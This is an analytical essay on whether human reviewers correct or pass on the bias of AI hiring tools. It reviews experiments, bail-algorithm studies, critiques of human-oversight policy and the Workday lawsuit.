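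The team recruited 575 people, who completed 2,300 screening trials. It dropped 345 trials in which the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, treating this as a sign of inattention, and another 429 because an error in the first wave had produced the wrong recommendation rates. This left 1,526 trials from 528 people.

Participants had to choose three people, and the analysis excluded anyone who chose the unqualified candidate, so every remaining selection had either a white or a non-white majority. The table gives the estimated probability of a white majority.

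| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-white | 75% | 70% |
| Severely pro-white | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately pro-non-white | 25% | 23% |
| Severely pro-non-white | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices followed its recommendations so closely that the difference was not statistically significant. They detectably resisted the AI only when its bias was severe, and even then only slightly. Human review did badly on both main comparisons, because reviewers barely improved on the AI's recommendations and their decisions were more biased than those they made without AI.

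The evidence is strongest for severe bias, where every comparison with no advice or neutral advice was statistically significant. For moderate bias, three of the eight comparisons were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

The 90% needs some translation, since it is the chance of a white majority and not the white share of the people chosen. If *p* is the probability of a white majority, the selection ratio, here the non-white selection rate divided by the white one, is:

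selection ratio = (2 − *p*) / (1 + *p*)

For high-status jobs, the ratio was about 1.01 without AI. It fell to 0.71 under moderately pro-white advice and 0.58 under severely pro-white advice, where participants chose about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the non-white ones.

In the severe condition, the ratio rose from zero in the AI's recommendations, which included no non-white candidates, to 0.58 in participants' choices. Most of this apparent correction came from the number of interview places, because the AI recommended only two people and participants had to choose three. Someone who accepted both recommendations and avoided the unqualified candidate had to add one non-white candidate, which gives a ratio of 0.50. A firm that interviews more people than its AI recommends may get a similar benefit if managers can see the other candidates.

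The AI's advice influenced participants about equally in both directions. For high-status jobs, severely pro-white advice raised the chance of a white majority by 41 percentage points compared with no advice, and severely pro-non-white advice lowered it by 40. Moderate advice moved it by 26 points one way and 24 the other. If participants had mainly used the AI as cover for their own racial preferences, advice that matched those preferences should have moved them further. This symmetry is some of the best evidence that people can pass on a bias they don't share.

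Two features of the design could have distorted the results. The trial without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness might explain a difference from later trials. That is unlikely, because the trials with neutral advice, which came in random order among the later ones, gave similar results to the trial without AI. Dropping the trials in which people chose the unqualified candidate is a bigger problem. Someone choosing at random would pick that candidate 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for someone who accepted two recommendations and chose the third person at random. The exclusion therefore removed more of the people who ignored the AI, so the remaining participants may look more compliant than the whole group was.

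### Who followed the AI

Participants followed the AI 90% of the time only when its bias was severe, meaning that it recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other. Wilson and colleagues recruited US residents, not a sample of hiring managers, through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and never had to work with anyone they chose. People often shorten the result to a claim that hiring managers follow biased AI 90% of the time, which misstates both when the figure applies and who took part.

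Most participants reported some experience of hiring or managing staff, and this made no detectable difference to their choices. That gives some reason to think managers would behave similarly, but the analysis was exploratory, and a little past management experience is not the same as professional recruiting. An experiment for the European Commission used professionals and found that their own preferences also shaped which advice they followed.

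A low opinion of the AI did not reliably stop people from following its advice. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, severely pro-non-white advice still lowered the chance of a white majority for high-status jobs by about 45 percentage points. But only 8% of participants, roughly 40 people, called the recommendations poor. About a quarter of them would have seen that advice for those jobs, so the estimate probably rests on around ten people.

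A larger group, about 15% of participants, said the recommendations were not important to their decisions. They changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with white candidates favoured for high-status jobs and non-white candidates for low-status ones. When the bias went against the stereotypes, their choices changed by 49 points. Perhaps they recognised the familiar kind of discrimination and resisted it. This would be encouraging, since historical bias often follows stereotypes, but the subgroup is small and the bias was extreme.

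The experiment also included an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links a racial group with words such as "competent" or "incompetent". Some employers use these tests in bias training. Participants took the test either before or after screening the résumés. According to the University of Washington's press release, bias dropped by 13% among those who took it first.

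The finding behind that number is weaker. People who took the test first made fewer choices that matched stereotypes about race and job status, and the overall pattern was statistically significant. For high-status jobs, their preference for Black or Hispanic candidates was about 13 percentage points higher. When they compared white and Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where their preference for Asian candidates was about 13 points lower. None of these individual differences was statistically significant.

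The test may have changed which candidates people favoured without making them rely less on the AI's recommendations. Its estimated effect did not differ significantly with the kind of advice people received, and the analysis included the trials with no AI. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from being reminded of stereotypes.

### When following the AI costs something

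The main objection to the experiment is that participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. Wilson and colleagues had 40 people rate the work histories beforehand and chose the four most similar for each job. This was necessary to separate the effect of race from the effect of merit, but it also meant that a participant who saw little difference between the candidates could reasonably use the AI's tick to break the tie. The experiment therefore cannot show that people would pass over a better candidate because an AI recommended someone else.

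Tie-breaking can still do a lot of harm. A popular vacancy may attract many adequate applicants for a few interview places, and if the AI favours the same group in every close call, a large disparity will follow. The manager may never notice, because the people hired will be good.

Evidence from real decisions suggests that AI's influence shrinks when cases differ and reviewers have other information. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, AI scores barely swayed university admissions officers. The officers had detailed files on applicants who differed in many ways. They were also professionals making real decisions, so the contrast with the Washington results can't be attributed to the quality of the candidates alone.

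An earlier hiring experiment had correct answers to check choices against, which the Washington study lacked. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers sets of eight real professional biographies with the names and job titles removed. The workers had to pick the four people who belonged to a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four belonged to one that is easily confused with it, such as physician. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, so a fair and accurate worker would pick as many women as men.

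Some workers had no help, while others saw four recommendations from one of three models. One model made random recommendations. Another was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a biography but ignores their order. The third was a small neural network, which can combine words in more complicated ways. The screen looked the same for all three models and showed no reasons for the recommendations.

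Working alone, people identified about 57% of the right biographies, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The bag-of-words model found about 83% and the neural network 85%. People went along with 70% to 81% of the bag-of-words model's errors, depending on the occupation, and 50% to 66% of the neural network's.

People do accept wrong recommendations when a task has a right answer. But Peng's workers were poor at the task on their own, and a person who is right 57% of the time has good reason to follow a model that is right 83% of the time. Some of the agreement would also have happened without the recommendations, because people and models can make the same mistake independently. The results therefore don't show that people abandon their own sound judgement.

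### Why one model's bias spread and another's did not

Peng and colleagues also measured whether the models' gender bias reached the final choices. They calculated the share of women in the target occupation whom people correctly picked and subtracted the corresponding share for men, so a positive gap means women had the advantage. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for the three occupations where people's choices showed a significant gap in at least one condition.

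| Who decides | Paralegal | Surgeon | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 | −6 | +10 |
| People with random advice | +7 | −13 | +3 |
| Neural network alone | +11 | −7 | +3 |
| People with neural network | +3 | −3 | +2 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | +23 | −16 | +4 |
| People with bag-of-words model | +15 | −16 | +7 |

People using the bag-of-words model favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons, as the model did, but those using the neural network showed no significant gap in any occupation. Peng and colleagues describe the network as unbiased on these tasks, but their results show that it had significant gaps in three of the six, including paralegal and surgeon. The network's bias was smaller than the bag-of-words model's, and people's decisions did not reproduce it.

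Peng and colleagues' explanation is that people trusted the bag-of-words model more because its simple associations between words and jobs made it easier to understand. But participants saw only the recommendations, so they had little chance to work out how either model worked. The bag-of-words model may instead have made mistakes that people were more likely to make themselves, since a word in a biography that misleads the model may also mislead a human reader. Peng and colleagues found that unaided people agreed with both models about equally often, but they did not report agreement separately for cases where the models were wrong.

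Another reason for caution is that much of the male advantage in the surgeon task may have come from people's own judgements or from chance. People who used the random model favoured men as surgeons by 13 points, although the model itself had no significant gender gap. That difference was significant and almost as large as the 16 points with the bag-of-words model.

People found about 72% of the right biographies with the bag-of-words model and 66% with the neural network, even though the network was slightly more accurate on its own. They gained more from the bag-of-words model because they followed it more, which probably also exposed them to more of its bias. A firm that tested only how much each tool improved its managers' accuracy would have chosen the bag-of-words model, which had the larger gender gaps.

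Peng and colleagues collected their data in 2019, and both of their trained models are very simple by current standards. The newer Washington experiment used simulated recommendations, so it could vary the amount of bias but not test whether the type of model matters. Neither experiment included the persuasive written reasons that modern language models can give.

### Bias that outlasts the AI

A manager who sees hundreds of recommendations may start to learn from them. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants classified cases either alone or with an AI that made systematic errors. The AI's errors influenced the participants who had its help, and they kept making the same errors when they later classified cases without it.

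*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a later study, describes the 2023 task as having clear rules and being easy to do well without help, and the AI's errors as noticeable. Participants were therefore not relying on the AI because the task was too hard, which makes the 2023 study better evidence than either hiring experiment that people will follow an AI against what they could see for themselves. The later study also found that warning people about AI errors reduced the bias they picked up.

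In these experiments, however, "bias" meant a systematic error in sorting medical cases that put no social group at a disadvantage. Choosing between job candidates is less clear-cut, and a manager may have no firm rule that would expose the AI's mistake, but may also start with stronger opinions.

More recent research has found similar learning elsewhere. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves. This happened across several kinds of judgement and algorithms, including a widely used image generator. The study on warnings also cites a case study of doctors whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Its researchers believed that the doctors had intuitively worked out what the model's predictions were based on.

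AI can also weaken reviewers' ability to judge cases unaided, even if it doesn't teach them any particular bias. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. A manager who has lost practice at reading applications would similarly be less able to notice a bad recommendation.

The field evidence from hiring does not show inherited bias so far. At Jobindex, recruiters who had used the AI's list then found a more gender-balanced group through their own searches than recruiters who had skipped it, the opposite of what inherited bias would predict. But the jobs for which recruiters used the list differed from those for which they skipped it. The same recruiter could also use the list for one job and skip it for the next, so recruiters who skipped it may already have learned from the AI.

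If managers absorb a model's bias, a firm that compares their decisions with and without the tool will underestimate its harm, because the bias is present in both sets of decisions. The firm would need to record how managers decide before it introduces the tool, or compare them with managers who have never used it. The tool may also continue to influence managers for a while after the firm switches it off.

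## The case that reviewers override to suit their own preferences

Managers who ignore an AI don't pass on its bias, but they may act on their own prejudice instead. On this view, human review is risky because it gives people discretion. Reviewers accept the recommendations they like and override the rest, so a fair AI can still lead to unfair decisions. A biased AI does the most harm when its users share its bias.

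### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical algorithm's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A manager who has seen an AI recommend one clearly unsuitable candidate may give up on it sooner than on a colleague with the same record.

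In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same three researchers found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A firm could take this as a reason to let managers adjust the AI's scores, but each adjustment also lets the manager's preferences affect the result.

Algorithm aversion doesn't by itself favour any group. A manager who discounts every recommendation equally weakens the AI's bias and brings back whatever bias of their own they had. With selective adherence, the advice adds to the manager's bias and rarely counteracts it.

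Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested selective adherence in Dutch experiments on public service decisions. In one, people were more willing to follow advice that matched group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear in a repeat of the test with civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

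Other evidence from outside management suggests that people choose which recommendations to follow. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people followed risk scores selectively, often amplifying existing biases. Selten and colleagues found that police officers followed AI advice when it matched their professional judgement.

The police result could have an innocent explanation. Someone who has examined a case and reached a conclusion has good reason to be more confident when a second source agrees. Selective adherence is discrimination only when the advice confirms a prejudice, so a test has to measure people's preferences separately from their judgement of the case.

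### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with professionals, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from human resources (HR) and half from banking. Each person saw 12 pairs of candidates and chose one from each pair to hire or to lend money to.

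The candidates were real people, although the jobs and loans existed only in the experiment. Earlier, 528 members of the public in the two countries had spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They had also decided how much they would repay if they borrowed 100 points and turned them into 300. HR professionals earned 4 points for every sum their candidate got right, minus a wage of 100 points. Bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid. Each 100 points was worth €4.30.

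For each candidate, the professionals saw gender, age group, nationality, education, income and an "interview" score, which came from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The researchers trained AI models to predict the candidates' results from the same kinds of information. The "generic" AI used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. Of the professionals, 477 had advice from the generic AI, 474 from the fair AI and 460 had none.

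The AI gave each candidate an overall grade on a five-step scale and a grade for each characteristic it used. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would not. Before choosing, all the professionals stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of candidate they favoured.

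The professionals followed both AIs to the same small extent. Even when the two candidates' grades differed by two steps, the largest difference the researchers allowed, the professionals chose the higher-graded candidate only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A news article from the EU Policy Lab (2025), *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, mentions that people were equally likely to follow either AI but leaves out how little they followed either one, which could give the impression that they deferred to both.

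The reviewers would have earned more by following the AI. The table shows the average result of the candidates they chose and of those the AI graded higher.

| | Generic AI | Fair AI | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sums, candidates HR staff chose | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Correct sums, candidates the AI preferred | 64.8 | 61.2 | – |
| Points repaid, candidates bankers chose | 109.8 | 107.2 | 109.1 |
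| Points repaid, candidates the AI preferred | 119.8 | 114.9 | – |

For an HR professional using the generic AI, the five extra sums were worth about 84 cents, so ignoring the advice cost little. The AI's lead may also be overstated, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same pool of candidates.

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance. Education and income are poor predictors of how fast someone can add numbers, and the AI had all the information about the candidates that the professionals had. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about managers who have met a candidate or know the team.

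The generic AI learned from the candidates' own results in the two tasks, not from the decisions of prejudiced managers. It discriminated because it used gender and nationality to predict those results. The experiment therefore shows how reviewers handle advice that favours one group, but not whether they could recognise bias that comes from past managers' decisions.

### Is this algorithm aversion?

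Gaudeul and colleagues describe the weak response as algorithm aversion. It fits the definition, because the professionals discounted advice that was better than their own judgement. But Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply, since the professionals got no feedback while choosing and never saw the AI make a mistake. The experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human, so the professionals may have discounted advice from any source.

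The professionals may also have had little idea how to choose. In the group without AI, the characteristics of the candidates and the professionals, together with the professionals' stated preferences, explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who choose almost at random will agree with any adviser about half the time, whatever they think of the advice.

In the University of Washington experiment, by contrast, people's choices followed moderately biased recommendations almost exactly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that whether algorithm aversion or automation bias dominates depends on the type of task and the level of automation. The Commission's professionals saw a few graded facts about each candidate instead of a full résumé, and earned money for choosing well. The experiments also differed in participants and time allowed, so we can't tell which difference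 mattered.

### How weakly followed advice changed the outcome

The professionals mostly disregarded the AI, but it still changed whom they chose. Without AI, they chose the woman over an otherwise equal man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI, this preference for women disappeared.

Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the generic AI turned the preference for women into discrimination against them. The longer report makes this look less certain, because it describes the overall effect as less discrimination against men and finds the reversal among male professionals, with a weaker effect among women. The gender grades shown beside each candidate had only a marginal influence.

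The evidence on nationality is clearer. Users of the generic AI chose Italians less often than professionals without AI did, and the nationality grades shifted choices towards Germans.

Following the AI weakly and still being swayed by it are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The 55% compares people's choices with the AI's, while the change in outcomes compares people who had the AI with people who did not. The preference for women was small to begin with, so it took little to reverse it. Suppose the AI prefers the man in every mixed pair, and a professional adopts its choice in a share *f* of them and otherwise chooses as before:

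share of women chosen = (1 − *f*) × 54.2%

Women's share falls below 50% once *f* exceeds about 8%. If the professional adopts the AI's choice in one pair out of ten, women's share is about 49%. The final choices then agree with the AI's only 51% of the time, so the professional would look almost entirely indifferent to the AI's recommendations. The real generic AI did not prefer the man in every pair, so its influence would have had to be somewhat stronger to push women's share below 50%.

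Advice can also influence people who don't adopt it outright. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes anchoring, where people start from the advice and don't adjust far enough from it. A small influence adds up when it always favours the same group, while a professional's other reasons for choosing may favour a man in one pair and a woman in the next.

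The professionals probably did well by the strict definition of correction, because their final choices were almost certainly less biased than the generic AI's recommendations. They went against the AI in 45% of the pairs where its grades differed most, and random reversals at that rate would remove nine tenths of any gap between the groups. But their choices were still worse for Italian candidates than those of professionals working without the AI. The professionals with the AI reduced its bias without removing it, and earned no more than they would have by choosing at random.

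### Did reviewers choose which advice to follow?

In their conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. Their analysis gives little support to this conclusion.

A simple model shows what selective adherence would require. For a pair with one woman and one man, suppose that:

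chance of choosing the woman = *a* + *b* × preference + *c* × AI + *d* × preference × AI

The preference variable is higher for people who favour women, and the AI variable is 1 for people using the AI and 0 otherwise. *b* is the effect of a person's preference without AI, *c* is the part of the AI's effect that is the same for everyone, and *d* is the part that depends on the person's preference. If people follow advice selectively, *d* can't be zero.

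The table uses invented numbers to show the difference for an AI that favours men.

| Professional favours | No AI | AI moves everyone equally | Selective adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 58% choose the woman | 50% | 57% |
| Men | 50% | 42% | 35% |
| Difference | 8 points | 8 points | 22 points |

Both kinds of response lower the average from 54% to 46%, so the average doesn't distinguish between them. With selective adherence, the AI barely affects people who favour women but strongly affects those who favour men, and the difference between the two groups grows.

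Gaudeul and colleagues found that stated preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as with none, so *d* was close to zero. The advice moved people with different preferences by similar amounts. The study could still have missed a moderate degree of selectivity, because each group had fewer than 500 people and their choices were very noisy.

Even someone who ignores the AI will agree with it more often when it shares their preferences. A banker who always picks Germans will agree with an AI that favours Germans and disagree with one that favours Italians, without being influenced by either. Gaudeul and colleagues may be describing this kind of agreement when they say that people follow the AI more often if its preferences match their own, but such agreement doesn't show that anyone used the AI selectively.

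The results by type of professional are inconclusive. The generic AI moved male professionals towards men more than it moved female professionals, which looks like selective adherence. But male professionals had favoured women when they worked without AI, so the advice went against what they would have done on their own. The report gives conflicting accounts of the nationality results. One passage describes a larger effect on Italian professionals, which would mean that the AI moved people away from their compatriots. Another describes a larger effect on Germans, which would fit selective adherence.

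Stated gender preferences were also a poor guide to people's choices. Overall, people who said they preferred women chose more women. But a separate analysis of the group without AI found that stated gender preferences had no measurable effect on choices, although preferences about nationality, age, income and interview scores did. Slightly more than half of all the professionals said they preferred men, yet those who chose without AI leaned towards women.

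There is better evidence that people's own biases persist when the AI is fair. German professionals were biased against Italians when they decided without AI, and a fair AI that ignored nationality did not change that bias. The outcome for a rejected Italian candidate is the same whether the German professional overrode the AI selectively or disregarded it altogether.

The difference matters to a firm deciding how to spend its money. If advice influences all managers about equally, a less biased AI will improve the decisions of both prejudiced and fair managers, although the prejudiced managers' decisions will still be worse. If managers follow advice selectively, a fair AI will have the least effect on prejudiced managers, who need it most. The experiment supports the first possibility, at least for weak preferences about strangers.

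### Could a fair AI make discrimination worse?

Even without selective adherence, a fair AI could in theory increase discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this argument, which they take from the economist Khan, with two job applicants. The woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man 6. The employer prefers men and will hire the woman only if her work would be at least 2 points better.

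Without AI, the employer might estimate the woman's quality at 8 and the man's at 5, and hire her because the gap is 3. A fair and perfectly accurate AI gives the true figures, 7 and 6. The gap is now only 1, and the employer hires the man. The woman loses the job because the AI corrected errors that had favored her.

The argument depends on how strong the prejudice is and how large the gap between the applicants is. If the woman were better by 3, accurate advice would guarantee her the job, while a bad guess might lead the employer to reject her. The argument also assumes that employers use the advice. In the experiment, stated preferences had no more influence with the fair AI than with no AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this more precise discrimination. But the professionals mostly ignored the AI, so the experiment was a weak test of what happens when prejudiced managers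 rely on it.

### Whose preferences?

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who had volunteered, and held workshops with seven of them. The preferences they described were often their employers'. Several said they would follow company policy even where it favoured certain characteristics, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One interviewee from finance asked whose perspective the decision should take and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

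The idea that reviewers pursue their own preferences is therefore too narrow. An unprejudiced manager may favour candidates who resemble past hires because the firm seems to want that. Choosing fair-minded reviewers would do little to prevent this if the pressure came from above. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

They also thought they were better than AI at judging what they called "soft" qualities, such as how a candidate came across in an interview. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that a reviewer's bias can also enter most easily in these judgments. If a manager overrides a low score because the candidate made a good impression, it is hard to tell whether the manager noticed something the AI missed or just liked someone similar to themselves.

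Thirteen volunteers can't represent all the professionals, and people are poor at reporting how they made their own decisions. In the experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed it. Users of the generic AI also rated it no less fair than users of the fair AI rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them it could lead them to discriminate.

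### Two more hiring experiments

Reviewers' preferences can affect their decisions even when they don't intend to discriminate. A recommendation that fits a reviewer's expectations may look right, so the reviewer doesn't check it further. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach simulated an algorithm that pre-selects job applicants and gave 260 people either biased or unbiased recommendations. About 60% did not notice the bias.

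Reviewers who don't notice an AI's bias may still pass it on, but they can't be knowingly using it as cover for their own. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a gender-biased AI. This suggests reviewers differ in whether they recognise bias, as well as in their preferences.

*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports a hiring experiment in Germany with a result that neither prejudice nor plain algorithm aversion explains well. Participants who had no recommendations often selected candidates from foreign backgrounds, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found discrimination in Germany, particularly against Turkish people. Participants were less likely to select such a candidate when the AI recommended that person. Personality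 tests showed no significant difference between the groups that might explain this.

The researchers suggest algorithm aversion as an explanation, but if people only ignored the AI, they would choose as they do without it. To select fewer of the people it recommends than they otherwise would, they have to react against its advice. Some may have felt that the AI was pushing them towards a particular choice, or the recommendation may have made them less worried about appearing prejudiced, but the experiment doesn't establish either explanation. A firm that introduces an AI to increase diversity could therefore reduce it.

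### An analogy from the courts

Bail decisions provide evidence on how professionals with real power use overrides, although judges work under different rules and pressures from managers. In Kentucky, judges saw a risk score for each defendant, and the state recommended releasing lower-risk defendants without requiring money. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, as critics of discretion would expect. Judges can see facts missing from the score, so the comparison doesn't prove that prejudice caused the whole difference.

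In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI advice to judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish useful knowledge that judges have and algorithms lack, such as whether a defendant has shown remorse, from noise that affects only judges, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. An override may come from either, or from a preference such as a belief in harsher punishment. They find that judges often override their tools, that the tools have had at most modest effects on decisions, and that little research shows when overriding helps.

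Judges also differ in how well they use this discretion. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) compared judges' overrides in bail cases with the algorithm's recommendations and found that only a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. If managers are similar, a firm-wide average could hide a few good reviewers among many who make the recommendations worse, and giving every manager the same power to override would ignore that difference.

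## The case that requiring human review gives false assurance

If managers pass on an AI's bias or replace it with their own, their firm can still tell applicants that a person made the final decision. Critics of mandatory review argue that a check that catches nothing can do harm if it reassures people so much that they stop asking whether the firm should use the system at all.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents from around the world and concluded that requiring human review gives false assurance. Green argues that people can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems seem acceptable and shift blame from those who built or bought a system to the person reviewing its output. The documents deal mainly with government, but Green thinks much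 of the argument applies elsewhere.

### What the policies ask of reviewers

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made "solely" by automated means | 20 | Token human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction |
| Stresses that the person deciding has discretion | 14 | People often override when they shouldn't |
| Requires "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

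Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to avoid. An organisation can have an employee click "accept" on every recommendation, and the decisions are then no longer solely automated by the letter of the law. Most of these laws also let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision, but applicants have to know about this right and can use it only after the harm has happened.

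Policies that call for "meaningful" input try to prevent such rubber-stamping by requiring that reviewers have the authority to override the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that most reviewers in high-stakes decisions already have this authority and often use it badly, that explanations of the system have not made reviewers better at catching its mistakes, and that people find it hard to set a recommendation aside even when told to.

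Green also points to the old automation problem that organisations usually adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. This objection is weaker when the system learned from biased records. A hiring model may beat managers only at predicting what past managers decided, so a manager could still be the better judge of who will do the job well.

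The claim that people can't oversee algorithms now looks too strong. Green acknowledged that staff in Allegheny County had overridden many of their tool's errors, and later studies found that the Jobindex recruiters and the Colorado child protection teams made less skewed decisions than the algorithm alone would have produced. Much of Green's evidence also concerns whether overrides improve predictive accuracy, but a reviewer can narrow a gap between groups while getting more individual cases wrong.

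The argument holds even if human review corrects bias in some workplaces but not others, because a rule that only requires review gives applicants no assurance that it works where they have applied.

### How review makes a flawed system acceptable

Green's main example of false assurance comes from the courts' use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that the tool was imperfect but let judges consult it in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

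Green finds this reasoning circular. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to look at it if it may not change any. An HR department that calls its AI ranking "only advisory" has the same problem. The ranking is worth paying for only if it affects whom managers interview, and then its bias can affect those choices too.

Public agencies have used similar arguments. Allegheny County's child welfare department wrote in 2019 that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their discretion. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers get. It praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it called the output a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

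Some regulators try to detect token review by looking at how often reviewers disagree with the algorithm. Under European and British data protection guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that frequent overrides look like quality control but don't make the algorithm better. An organisation that trusts a system only when people often override it should improve the system or stop using it.

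Even effective review would not fully resolve Green's concerns, because Green considers some uses of algorithms, such as police facial recognition, objectionable however accurate they become. Good reviewers would make such systems harder to oppose. This argument supports prohibiting particular uses, but it is less relevant to a tool for an ordinary task such as choosing whom to interview.

This part of the argument depends on what would have happened without the promise of review. Green shows that officials and judges cited human discretion to defend these systems, but not that they would otherwise have abandoned them. A company with 5,000 applications to read may buy screening software whether or not the law requires human review.

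### Who takes the blame

In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief agreed, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The chief had earlier admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible for the arrest than the officers who followed it.

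In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct display of the water level in a key tank. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Managers had known about problems with a clogged pipe for weeks but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,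 but objects to judging their mistakes apart from the design and management decisions behind them.

A manager who approves a biased shortlist is in a similar position. The manager didn't choose the training data and may never see the applicants the AI left out. But managers usually have more control than the operators had, and can often ask for more files or take another day. How much blame they deserve depends on the time, information and authority the firm gave them. A manager who overrides a fair recommendation out of prejudice deserves a lot of blame. Green and Elish both argue from individual cases, which show that blame can fall on the wrong person but not how often it does.

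### The lawsuit against Workday

In a US lawsuit filed in 2023, Derek Mobley seeks to place the blame on the vendor instead. He claims that hiring software sold by Workday discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). By June 2026 a federal judge had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the software discriminated.

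Workday has also argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this claim "odd" and warned that the company's reasoning could expose it to the laws of every other state.

Human review may also have come too late in this case. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports Mobley's allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. If that is true, a careful manager at the end of the process could not have helped, because his application would never have arrived. An employer could truthfully say that a person chose everyone it hired, even if software alone had rejected most of the applicants.

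Other American rules make human review a condition of using a system. A 2020 Washington State law in Green's survey lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". It is therefore important to know whether the review works.

### What European law requires

With several exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Official guidance adds that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture".

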